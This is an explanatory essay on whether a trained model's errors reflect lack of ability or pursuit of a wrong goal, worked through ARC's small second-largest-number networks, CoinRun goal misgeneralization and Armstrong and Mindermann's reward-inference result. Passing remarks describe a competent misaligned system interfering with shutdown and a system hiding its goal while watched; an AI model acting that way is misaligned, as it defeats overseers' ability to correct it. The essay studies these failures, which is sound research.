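# Whether a model that took a shortcut can know what its designers wanted

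## What is the difference between failing at a task and aiming at another one?

A trained computer model can give a wrong answer because it cannot work out the right one or because it is answering a different question. AI safety researchers treat these as two kinds of failure but disagree about where to draw the line between them. The problem arises even in very small models. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a neural network meant to report the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. In the shorter list (3, 9, 5), counting positions from zero, the right answer is 2, because 5 is in that position. The network is right on 95.3% of lists.

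A neural network is a function built from simple arithmetic. It multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a fixed rule (this one replaces every negative sum with zero) and repeats. This network has 432 weights. It gives each position in the list a score, and its answer is the position with the highest score. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network one example after another, measuring how bad its answers are, and adjusting each weight slightly to make them less bad. This measure is called the training loss. ARC used cross-entropy loss, which turns the ten scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the right position. A probability of 0.9 there gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training distribution is which inputs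 appear in training and how often. Training mainly shapes how the network handles common inputs. Its answers on rare or new inputs are whatever the weights happen to produce.

The intended task is what the designers want the model to do, and it can differ both from what the loss rewarded and from what the finished network does. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on most training inputs without carrying out the intended task. Suppose the designers want a model to find the second-largest number in a list, and in nearly all the training lists that number comes directly after the largest. A model that finds the largest number and outputs the next one would get a very low loss.

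Suppose two hypothetical networks are given the list (9, 5.00, 5.01), where the right answer is position 2. The first compares the numbers as it should, but its arithmetic is too coarse to distinguish 5.00 from 5.01, and it answers 1. The second finds the 9, moves one position to the right, and also answers 1. The first has committed a capability failure, meaning that its output is wrong because it cannot compute the right one. The second has committed an objective failure, meaning that its output is wrong because it is competently aiming at something other than the intended task. "Aiming" here means that the network does well at some other task and continues to do so when the inputs change; it doesn't imply feelings or plans. Given the list (9, 1, 5), the first network correctly answers 2, while the second still answers 1.

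### Robustness on two axes

The usual measure of how a model copes with unfamiliar inputs is the drop in its score. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) argues for two measures instead. The note came out of work on mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for outputs scoring well by some objective. That objective may differ from the base objective, the one that training rewarded. Since training selects for good scores, Mikulik expects such a model to behave well on the training distribution. Away from it, the model may break and achieve nothing, or it may stay competent and achieve an objective other than the base objective. Both outcomes score badly, so the drop in score doesn't distinguish them. Mikulik therefore proposed plotting capability on one axis and alignment on the other.

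On that plot, more robustness is sometimes worse. A capable enough model that keeps its skills but loses its objective could interfere with attempts to shut it down, and Mikulik would rather have some systems become totally confused. According to the note, nobody had an obvious way to measure either axis. A commenter, William_S, suggested a way to measure capability: infer from the system's behaviour on new inputs which reward it seems to pursue, train a fresh system to do equally well by that reward, and count the training steps this takes. The method depends on inferring a reward from behaviour, which later commenters had trouble with.

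In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced the second kind of failure. In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns from rewards for its actions, without being shown correct answers. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. They counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization, their name for an objective failure, if it missed the coin but reached the end. Both aims require dodging obstacles, so observers can see that the agent still had that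 skill.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. The first treats the agent as pursuing a reward and averages over many candidate rewards. The second treats it as a device with a fixed way of behaving and no goal, and averages over many candidate devices. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation makes the path more probable, on average, than the second does ($p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$). In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) drew on a definition from the paper on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to add a requirement that the model also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting.

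That requirement changes how to classify the hypothetical network that steps to the right. Its weights may contain nothing that could find a second-largest number, in which case it does the wrong task well but cannot do the right one. Langosco and colleagues' definition, if extended to lists, can still count this as a wrong goal, but Shah and colleagues' definition cannot.

Few real cases are as clear as CoinRun, and even there "move right" is a hypothesis about what the agent learned. The agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and it took further experiments to favour "move right" over that explanation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says the two failures are often hard to tell apart, and nobody can yet show conclusively that a system in one of these examples has learned the goal its behaviour suggests.

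### The panda and the planning robot

In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, a reader asked whether there is any failure of capability that is not also a failure of objective. Someone replied with an adversarial example, a picture of a panda that an image classifier mislabels after a pattern too faint for a person to notice is added. They argued that a classifier contains no mesa-optimiser, so it has no inner objective that could be wrong, and the error can only be a failure of capability. The reader objected that if the objective is "classify pandas accurately", the classifier has failed at that too.

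A longer reply attributed the failure to the loss, to the extent that it was not a failure of ability. A classifier lowers its loss on the training distribution by using any pattern that helps, including fragile ones that a slight disturbance can flip, and the loss does not reward full robustness to such disturbances. On this account, the classifier did what the loss rewarded, but the loss was a poor proxy for what people wanted.

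The reader's objection is too broad. If a system's objective is by definition whatever its designers wanted, then every wrong answer is an objective failure and the term distinguishes nothing. The narrower question about the panda is whether the classifier accurately detects patterns in the altered picture that went with another label in training, or whether its computation simply fails. Langosco and colleagues mention adversarial examples for this reason, asking whether they are bugs or features. They think the two kinds of failure are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. The distinction is easier to draw for a game-playing agent, because understanding how the game responds to actions can stand for capability and the reward can stand for the goal. The networks that look for the second-largest number are trained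 by supervised learning, so the two failures are difficult to separate in their case too.

In the same reply, the commenter considered a more general worry, that there may be no alignment without capability because a sufficiently dumb model "can't know what you want". Every lack of ability would then also be a lack of alignment, and Mikulik's two axes would no longer be separate. The commenter answered with the example of robots that plan by search. Such a robot doesn't have to learn its objective, because an engineer writes it down as a reward function and a search program looks for movements that score well on it. In new surroundings the robot often scores badly on that same function because finding a good plan is too hard for the search. The objective is still in the code, unchanged, and the question of whether the robot "knows" it hardly arises.

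When the reader asked for examples, the commenter, a doctoral student of the roboticist Anca Dragan, pointed to *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (2021). In model predictive control, a robot plans a short stretch ahead, optimises its path over that stretch, and replans at every step. The method's known weaknesses are that the horizon is short, the search can settle on a plan that is only better than similar plans, and the planning doesn't account for later replanning. The paper compensates for these weaknesses in a self-driving car by giving the planner a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) that differs from the true one, chosen so that the resulting drive does well by the true one. One such cost function led the car to put off a decision until it had more information. A car with the true objective in its code can therefore do worse, by that objective, than a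 car with an altered one, which is hard to describe as anything except a weakness in planning.

Any failure can be explained as the pursuit of a wrong objective. If we assume that the clumsy robot plans perfectly, we can work out a reward for which its movements are the best possible. That reward will differ from the one the engineer wrote, and the robot's clumsiness will look like a strange preference. The commenter granted that this is always possible but thought it went too far, since people usually have other information to go on. For the robot, they can read the reward in the code. They can't do the same with a trained network, because the loss is part of the training program and isn't written anywhere in the finished network. So the robots show that pure capability failures exist, but they don't give us a way to recognise one in a panda classifier or in 432 weights that process a list.

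### Trying to do what the operator wants

A year before Mikulik's note, Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) proposed a definition of alignment that allows for incompetence. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns A's motive and leaves out its knowledge and ability. Suppose A thinks H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls A aligned because it is trying to do what H wants under that description (philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading), even though buying apples is not what H wants (the *de re* reading). Knowing more about H would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano later used the more specific name "intent alignment" in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021).

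The apples example fits awkwardly with the two kinds of failure. The assistant competently buys something H did not want, which looks like an objective failure, yet by Christiano's definition its motive is fine. Unlike an assistant that simply aims to buy apples, it changes its shopping list when H mentions oranges.

Nobody can mention oranges to a network whose only input is ten numbers. Christiano allows that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low capabilities, and that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with its operator, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. He also warns against equating a system's motive with the objective that training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be a mistake to conclude that humans are out to maximise it. So neither the loss nor the operator's wishes can settle what the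 small networks are aiming at. They can be said to aim at a task only in the weaker sense that they in fact perform it well.

### Why the distinction matters

The two failures need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two learned parts, a transition model that predicts what each action leads to and a reward model that rates the results. A better transition model ordinarily makes the system more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions let the system pursue the wrong goal more effectively, and the usual ways of improving generalisation may do nothing or do harm. The commenter who brought up the robots similarly expected that capability failures might go away as models grow, while alignment failures got worse. Langosco and colleagues also see a difference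 in the possible harm. A system that fails at its task can only cause accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

More training can correct an objective failure if it is the right kind. CoinRun generates its levels by program, so the agent had already seen many different obstacles, but that variety alone did not help. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, so that running to the end and fetching the coin earned different rewards, greatly reduced the failure.

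Making a model larger also doesn't reliably fix failures that look like incompetence. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that AlphaZero-style systems were still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack despite being superhuman in their narrow domain. If the panda error is a failure of ability, it belongs to a class of failures that high average ability has not eliminated.

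Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how failures change with size. They put the same question to a language model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the distance of the average answer from the right one, and variance, the scatter of the answers:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

The experimenters take bias as a sign that a model is consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and variance as a sign that it is erratic. Within the Qwen3 family, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models did better on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest ones, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though that trend is noisy. This gives little support to the idea that scale alone turns an erratic model into one that competently pursues the wrong goal.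 But the experimenters chose tasks on which they believed the scoring matched the intention. Where it doesn't, part of the bias is the gap between what training rewards and what the designers meant, and they worry that this part would come to dominate as greater capability reduces the rest of the error.

Consistency is an uncertain sign of aim. A network trained to find the second-largest number in a list involves no chance once training is over, so it always gives the same answer for the same list. If it is given that list 30 times, all of its error counts as bias, whether it cannot tell 5.00 from 5.01 or is picking the number to the right of the largest one.

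## What does a small network trained to find the second-largest number compute?

ARC released *AlgZoo* in January 2026 as a set of test cases for people who try to explain neural networks by reading their weights. The models have between 8 and 1,408 weights and fall into four families, one for each simple task. ARC has spent by far the longest on the networks that look for the position of the second-largest number in a list. Programmers call the position of the largest number the argmax, so this one is the second argmax.

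In its post about the models, ARC asks why they are right as often as they are. It doesn't ask whether a network knows what its designers wanted or is trying to do it. The networks are still convenient for studying that question, because the right algorithm can be stated in one sentence and every weight can be inspected. Interpreting the weights is hard, though, and the largest network that ARC claims to understand more or less fully has 32 weights.

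### Reading a list one number at a time

The networks are recurrent, which means that they take in the list one number at a time and update a small memory after each one. The memory consists of the values of $d$ hidden neurons, all of which start at zero. After the last of the $n$ numbers, the network turns the final values into one score for each position:

$$h_0 = 0,\qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\right),\qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh}h_n$$

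Here $x_t$ is the number at position $t$, and $h_t$ is the list of hidden values after $t$ numbers. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, and the scores are usually called logits. The matrix $W^{hi}$ has one weight per neuron for the incoming number, $W^{hh}$ has one for every ordered pair of neurons, and $W^{oh}$ has one for every pairing of a position with a neuron. A network with $d$ neurons that reads $n$ numbers therefore has $d + d^2 + nd$ weights. Two neurons and two numbers give 10 weights, four neurons and three numbers give 32, and sixteen neurons and ten numbers give 432.

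The network applies the same weights at every step, so any record of a number's position has to come from the way the hidden values change as later numbers arrive. The formulas also contain no constant term, so multiplying a whole list by 10, for example from (0.3, 0.5) to (3, 5), multiplies every score by 10 and leaves the answer the same.

Finding the largest number would have been too easy a task, because a network can solve it by using each number as the score for its own position (Wu, 2025, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard thesis written mostly during a stay at ARC). Finding the second-largest number is one of the simplest tasks that requires more than that.

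The training lists are random. Each number comes independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve centred on zero, with about two thirds of its values between −1 and 1. Exact ties have probability zero under this distribution. Near ties, in which the numbers to be compared are almost equal, do turn up, and they turn up more often in longer lists because the numbers are more crowded. In symbols, with $k$ for the right position, the cross-entropy loss on a list is

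$$\text{loss} = -\log\frac{e^{\text{logit}_k}}{\sum_j e^{\text{logit}_j}}$$

ARC added a small amount of weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero.

The designers want right answers, but the usual training method can't optimize accuracy directly. A slight change in a weight almost never alters which position has the highest score on any of the sampled lists, so accuracy on those lists stays flat and can't guide the training. Cross-entropy can because it changes smoothly, but lower cross-entropy doesn't always mean higher accuracy. For lists of three numbers, Wu found a way to compute a network's exact accuracy from its weights, and used it to continue training a network with three hidden neurons. Accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.4% while the cross-entropy loss got worse. The training was unstable, and accuracy later fell to 83.1% for a while. Still, a network of that size can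 do the intended task better than it did with the weights its loss led to, even though every training list came with the correct answer.

### Two numbers and ten weights

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. Call its two hidden values $u$ and $v$. Each incoming number $x$ changes them as follows, where the values on the right are those from before the step:

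$$u \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - u + v\right),\qquad v \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\left(u - v - x\right)$$

At the end, the score for position 0 is $u - v$ and the score for position 1 is $v - u$.

Take the list (3, 5). When the network reads the 3, the two sums are 3 and −3, and ReLU turns them into hidden values of (3, 0). When it reads the 5, the first neuron's sum is −3 + 0 + 5 = 2 and the second's is 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, so the hidden values become (2, 0). The scores are then 2 for position 0 and −2 for position 1, so the network outputs position 0, where the 3 is.

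The same arithmetic works for any pair. After the second number, one neuron holds the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_0$, the other holds the amount by which $x_0$ exceeds $x_1$, and at most one of these is above zero. The scores for $x_0$ and $x_1$ are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$, so the smaller number always has the higher score.

A network can answer every input correctly and still have a high loss, because cross-entropy also depends on how far the correct position's score exceeds the other. On (3, 5), the hand-built network gives the right position a probability of 0.98, for a loss of about 0.02. On (0.1, 0.2), the scores are only 0.1 and −0.1, so the probability is 0.55 and the loss is about 0.6. Multiplying the four output weights by 100 would bring that loss almost to zero without changing any answer.

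The trained network has the same pattern of signs as the hand-built one, once each neuron has been rescaled in a way that leaves the outputs alone. Its weights have other sizes, though. The score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 always has the form

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$$

with both coefficients positive. If $\Delta$ is negative the answer is position 0, and if it is positive the answer is position 1. The coefficients depend on which neurons ReLU has set to zero, and this divides the plane of possible pairs into six regions.

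Four of the regions lie wholly on one side of the line $x_0 = x_1$. Their coefficients are unequal, but in a harmless direction. For instance, when both numbers are positive and $x_1$ is well above $x_0$, $a_1$ is the larger coefficient, which only exaggerates the existing difference. The line runs through the other two regions, one with both numbers positive and one with both negative. There, $a_0$ and $a_1$ must be equal for the network to separate the pairs correctly, and training brought them to within about 1 part in 2,048 ($2^{11}$).

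Suppose $a_0$ is the larger by that amount. On (1.0000, 1.0002), the network in effect compares 1.0005 with 1.0002 and answers position 1, which is wrong. On (1.00, 1.01), the numbers differ by far more than the coefficients do, so the answer is right. The network makes errors only when the two numbers differ by less than about 0.05%.

A little geometry gives the error rate. If each pair is a point in the plane, the correct boundary between the two answers is the diagonal. The network's boundary has a slope that is off by about 1/2,048, which puts it at an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian to the diagonal. The network gets the pairs in between wrong. There are two such slivers, one in each of the regions that the diagonal crosses, and together they take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full turn of $2\pi$. Pairs of Gaussian numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin,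 so the share of wrong answers is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

ARC also measured the error rate directly, and it was very close to this figure. Estimating it precisely by sampling would have required tens of thousands of lists, whereas the calculation took a few operations.

This network is much like the hypothetical one that could not distinguish 5.00 from 5.01, but on a finer scale. The exact version also has two neurons and ten weights, so the network's size does not explain its mistakes. Training came very close to that solution but did not reach it.

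### Three numbers and thirty-two weights

The network for lists of three numbers has four hidden neurons and is 98.5% accurate. ARC analysed it in broadly the same way, region by region, but had to use approximate symmetries among the weights to limit the number of checks. The analysis again led ARC to build a better network by hand, which is 99.99% accurate.

One neuron seems to make a large difference in networks this small. Wu's network for three numbers had three neurons and reached 83.8% accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy training, nearly 15 percentage points below ARC's network with four neurons. The two networks come from different training runs, so the comparison is rough.

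Checking the regions one at a time soon becomes impossible. Wu shows that a network with $d$ neurons reading $n$ numbers has at most $2^{nd}$ regions, because each neuron is either at zero or above it at each step. For two numbers and two neurons the limit is 16, and only six of those regions matter. The limit rises to 4,096 for three numbers and four neurons, and to $2^{160}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, for ten numbers and sixteen neurons.

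### Ten numbers and 432 weights

For the network with 432 weights and 95.3% accuracy, ARC therefore looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning. The first two are neurons 2 and 4, which take almost nothing from the other fourteen. After rescaling, their weights are close to whole numbers, and with those whole numbers each step does the following, where $x$ is again the incoming number:

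$$n_2 \leftarrow n_2 + n_4,\qquad n_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - n_2 - n_4\right)$$

The sum of the two neurons, $n_2 + n_4$, is a running maximum, meaning the largest number so far, or zero if every number so far has been negative. If the sum equals the running maximum $M$ before a step, then after the step neuron 2 holds $M$, and neuron 4 holds $x - M$ if the new number $x$ is larger than $M$ and zero otherwise. Their sum is then the larger of $x$ and $M$, which is the new running maximum. Both neurons start at zero, so the sum is correct at the start and at every later step. Neuron 2 alone holds the running maximum of every number except the latest.

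Three more neurons build on these two, again to a good approximation:

$$n_6 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\left(n_2 - x\right),\qquad n_7 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\left(n_2 + n_4 - x\right)$$

$$n_1 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\left(n_2 + n_4 + n_6 - n_7 - x\right)$$

If a list begins 3, 9, 5, 2, these rules give the following values.

| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
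|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number, which after the last row is 9 − 2 = 7. Neurons 6 and 1 hold a similar difference, but each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, here the 5. The largest remaining number is still 9, so the neuron's value is also 7. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that, here the 9. The largest remaining number is then 5, so the neuron's value is 5 − 2 = 3.

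ARC calls these leave-one-out maximums, and they are useful for finding the second-largest number. Leaving a number out of a list lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the table, the gap between neurons 7 and 1 shows that the omitted number was the largest, and adding the latest number back to neuron 1 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the second-largest number so far.

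By the end of a list of ten, neurons 2, 6 and 1 hold maximums that leave out positions 9, 8 and 7. ARC built a network by hand that extends this idea to all ten positions and reaches 99% accuracy. It needs 22 hidden neurons and 726 weights, while the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights. The hand-built network shows that leave-one-out maximums are a good way to do the task, but it doesn't show that a network the size of the trained one could reach that accuracy this way. For lists of two numbers, by contrast, the perfect network and the trained one are the same size.

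Because the running maximum includes a zero, it can't fall below zero and so can't record a negative second-largest number. The second-largest number is negative when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, which happens on 11 lists in 1,024, or about 1.1%.

ARC's account of the trained network covers these five neurons. Most of the other eleven are densely connected, with no small group that can be studied separately, and ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. The whole-number weights are also approximations, and their errors grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC has not been able to combine these findings into a calculation that yields 95.3%, as the calculation for two numbers yields 1 in 13,000. The findings also cover only one network; ARC has published others of the same design and expects them to be fairly similar,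 but has not analysed them.

### What a real shortcut would look like

For comparison, imagine a network that picks the second-largest number from all but the last entry in a list. On (9, 5, 3), it compares only 9 and 5 and correctly outputs position 1. On (3, 9, 5), it compares only 3 and 9 and outputs position 0, which is wrong because the second-largest number is 5, the last entry.

How often this rule works depends only on the rank of the last number:

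- If the last number is the largest, the right answer is the largest of the earlier numbers, and the rule picks the second-largest of them.
- If the last number is the second-largest, the right answer is the last position, which the rule never gives.
- If the last number ranks third or lower, leaving it out makes no difference and the rule is right.

The numbers are independent and come from the same distribution, so the last one is equally likely to have any of the $n$ ranks. Two of those ranks cause an error. For lists of three or more numbers,

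$$P(\text{right}) = 1 - \frac{2}{n}$$

For ten numbers, the rule gets 80% of lists right even though it ignores one of the numbers, which makes it a clear example of a shortcut.

It would also be easy to build from parts like those ARC found. Neuron 2 gives almost no weight to the incoming number, so a new number reaches it only one step later, through neuron 4. If the output depended only on neurons with this delay, the last entry would never affect the answer.

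The trained network can't be ignoring the last number, because no rule that does so gets anywhere near 95.3%. Whenever the second-largest of the first nine numbers is above zero, the last number is more likely than not to fall below it, so the shortcut's answer is the best guess available. The second-largest of the nine is below zero on only about 2% of lists. Even the best possible rule that ignores the last number would therefore be right less than 82% of the time.

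The accuracy figure doesn't rule out other shortcuts. On lists of 43 numbers, ignoring the last entry would be right 95.3% of the time, the same score that the trained network gets on lists of ten. The weights are better evidence. In the smallest network, they carry out the comparison the task requires, with coefficients that are very slightly out of balance, and it would be odd to call that a shortcut. The evidence is more mixed in the network for ten numbers. A running maximum would be useful to many rules, including the one that steps to the right of the largest number. Leave-one-out maximums are harder to explain unless the network is doing something close to the intended task. A commenter on ARC's post also reported that the network gets every list right when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero.

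So the trained networks contain parts of the right algorithm, and it is doubtful whether they take a shortcut at all. In the network with 432 weights, the doubt is about the eleven neurons that ARC could not explain. These neurons may carry out a rough version of the same algorithm for the remaining positions, with fewer neurons than it needs, or they may follow a cruder rule that works on most random lists.

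## Do a network's outputs show which task it is aiming at?

A network's outputs can't show which of two tasks it is aiming at if both tasks have the same answer on every input. ARC describes its ten-weight network as looking for the second-largest of two numbers, but that is also the smallest, so "looks for the smallest number" fits the network's answers equally well. With three numbers, the second-largest is also the second-smallest and the median, or middle number. Even if the 32-weight network answered every list correctly, its answers would not show which of these it was looking for.

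Testing the two-number network on longer lists doesn't help, because it has output weights for only two positions. If we feed it a third number anyway, the version that ARC built by hand gives position 0 a score of $x_0 - x_1 + x_2$ and position 1 the negative of that. On (3, 9, 5) the scores are −1 and 1, so the network picks position 1, which holds the largest number and is the wrong answer for both tasks.

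The training run would not differ between the two tasks either. If the programmers had written "smallest" instead of "second-largest" in the training program, every two-number list would have had the same right answer. With the same random lists and starting weights, every loss would have been the same, and training would have produced exactly the same ten weights.

In a list of ten different numbers, the second-largest and the second-smallest are always in different positions, so a network's outputs can distinguish the two tasks. The network with 432 weights picks the second-largest on 95.3% of lists, so it can pick the second-smallest, or any other rank, on at most 4.7%. The shortcut that ignores the last entry matches the network more often, but it gives a wrong answer on 20% of lists, so the network must differ from it on at least 15.3%.

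Outputs therefore rule out many tasks, but they don't show whether the remaining 4.7% of answers are failed attempts at finding the second-largest number or successful attempts at a slightly different task. This is easier to examine in the two-number network, because its errors have a known form.

### Two descriptions of the same ten weights

When its two numbers are close together, the small network in effect compares $a_0x_0$ with $a_1x_1$, where the coefficients are almost equal. On the near-miss description, the network is trying to compare $x_0$ with $x_1$ and gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. On the tilted description, its task is to compare $a_0x_0$ with $a_1x_1$, and it never errs. Both descriptions fit every weight and every output, and they differ only on whether any of the outputs are mistakes.

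The tilted description has the better record, with no errors to explain. But it looks contrived, because if the network were aiming at a tilted comparison, it would be a strange coincidence for the tilt to be so small. ARC measures this coincidence with a method it calls surprise accounting, which counts in bits how unlikely the facts behind an explanation are. One bit is the surprise of a coin toss. Finding the coefficients equal to within 1 part in $2^{11}$ carries about 11 bits of surprise, and this happens in two regions, for a total of about 22 bits. That corresponds to odds of about 1 in 4 million if the coefficients were unrelated. ARC's whole explanation of the network carries around 40 bits of surprise. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in the training, since training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal.

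This is good evidence that the coefficients are not nearly equal by accident. But it concerns how the weights came about, and someone who prefers the tilted description can accept all of it. Unequal coefficients raise the loss, so training pushed them together, but it stopped before they were equal, and the finished network compares $a_0x_0$ with $a_1x_1$. Christiano's warning against equating a system's motive with what training optimised applies here too. Whether a history of selection can determine what an internal state is about is a question for philosophical theories of content.

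The argument also weakens gradually as the tilt grows. If the coefficients had come out as 2 and 1 everywhere, the network would compare $2x_0$ with $x_1$ and be wrong on about 10% of pairs. It would be hard to say whether it was comparing two numbers badly or comparing double the first with the second well. At 1 part in 2,048, nearly everyone would call the deviation an error, as they would with a kitchen scale that is off by 0.05%. But the scale's deviation is an error because its owner wants to know what the flour weighs. Calling the network a near miss is reasonable for the same reason. It judges the network against a task that people had in mind, and the outputs don't supply that task.

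### Any reward fits, given the right planner

The choice between the two descriptions is a small case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can work out what a person wants from what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning programs attempt this by inferring a reward from observed behaviour. Most of them assume that the person acts optimally, apart from random slips at most. But people also err in systematic ways, so the observer has two unknowns to infer: the reward $R$, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the planner $p$, the possibly flawed procedure that turns a reward into behaviour.

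The person's policy, $\pi$, is what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy if together they produce it:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy $\pi$, so further watching would reveal nothing new. Even then, every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any reward we can choose a planner (a map from rewards to policies) that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Suppose a machine is built to help this person. Whatever it does, there is some reward it cannot rule out under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

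In other cases, behaviour is ambiguous only because the observer hasn't seen enough of it. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, contrasts a system whose goal has drifted from the intended one with a system that hides its goal while people are watching. The two can look alike under observation, but in Young's model the second behaves differently when unobserved, so a wider range of outputs could expose it. A network whose only input is ten numbers cannot detect an observer. Anyone can run it on any list, yet the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains.

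To apply their result to the network with 432 weights, treat each list as a situation and each answer as an action. The policy is then the network's answer to every possible list. A natural description has a reward of 1 for the position of the second-largest number, 0 for any other position, and a planner that usually finds the rewarded position but sometimes fails. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs, which they call degenerate, and each of them reproduces exactly the same answers:

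- A perfect planner with a fitted reward. The reward is 1 for whichever position the network in fact outputs and 0 for the others, and the planner always picks the highest reward. On this description the network never errs.
- A planner that minimises, with the negated reward. The reward is −1 for whichever position the network outputs and 0 for the others, and the planner always picks the lowest. Every answer the network gives is then the worst one available to it.
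- A planner that ignores the reward. It outputs the network's answers regardless, so the reward can be zero everywhere, or it can favour the largest number, or anything else.

The tilted description of the two-number network is a compact version of the first of these pairs. Its reward includes the coefficients, and its planner is perfect.

The minus-sign trick also works on the natural description. Suppose the network is trying to avoid the second-largest number, but its planner nearly always does the opposite of what would earn reward. The network then succeeds only when it gives what we would normally call a wrong answer. Nobody would believe this description, but it predicts every output correctly.

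The ambiguity can remain even when we know an agent's whole program. In an informal version of the argument, Armstrong imagines an agent that keeps pressing one button, but switches to another whenever an outsider presses a button marked X. The agent may want to press the first button and be forced to switch by X, or it may want to press the second and be able to do so only when X is pressed. X may also change which of the two it enjoys pressing. All three interpretations fit the program, which contains only the rule for switching.

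### Would a simpler description win?

Scientists constantly choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one. This preference is Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make it precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Write $K$ for that length. Any compatible pair yields the policy, since a short piece of code can apply the planner to the reward. In the other direction, a short piece of code can turn the policy into the planner that ignores its reward, here written $p_\pi$. If neither piece of code is longer than $c$, then

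$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c, \qquad K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c$$

and therefore

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + 2c$$

The last line holds for every compatible pair, including the one that people would consider sensible, so the sensible pair can be at most a few lines of code shorter than the degenerate one. The same reasoning covers the other two degenerate pairs, and putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward hardly changes the length. A rigged programming language could make the sensible pair very short, so the result holds only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable languages, in which $c$ is small.

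They go further and conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, but their support for this is weaker. They note that human biases take many numbers to describe. For example, irrelevant digits from a social security number shift what people will pay for goods, and the shift seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and centuries of work have produced no simple method for separating motives from mistakes. This suggests that a sensible account of a person is complicated. But a person's behaviour is complicated too, and its shortest description might include the person's actual motives and ways of thinking. In that case the sensible pair would be slightly shorter than the degenerate ones. The inequality still limits the difference to $2c$, which is weak support for a conclusion about someone's wishes.

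Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't fix the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs can stay close to minimum complexity even when the measure also counts running time. Requiring a simple reward fails because no reward is simpler than zero. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but mixtures of them could still meet the requirement. For example, the network's planner could ignore the reward on lists that begin with a positive number and pursue a fitted reward perfectly on the rest.

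For the second-argmax network, a description that uses the intended task as the reward is about as long as one that uses a reward fitted to the network's answers. The intended task, "pick the second-largest number", takes one sentence, while the fitted reward seems to require all 432 weights. But a planner that pursues the one-sentence reward has to make the network's errors on exactly the right lists, and nobody has found a shorter way to specify those lists than to run the network. The planner therefore needs the 432 weights instead. In the two-number network, too, the near-miss and tilted descriptions need the same coefficients, the first to specify where the planner goes wrong and the second to specify the reward.

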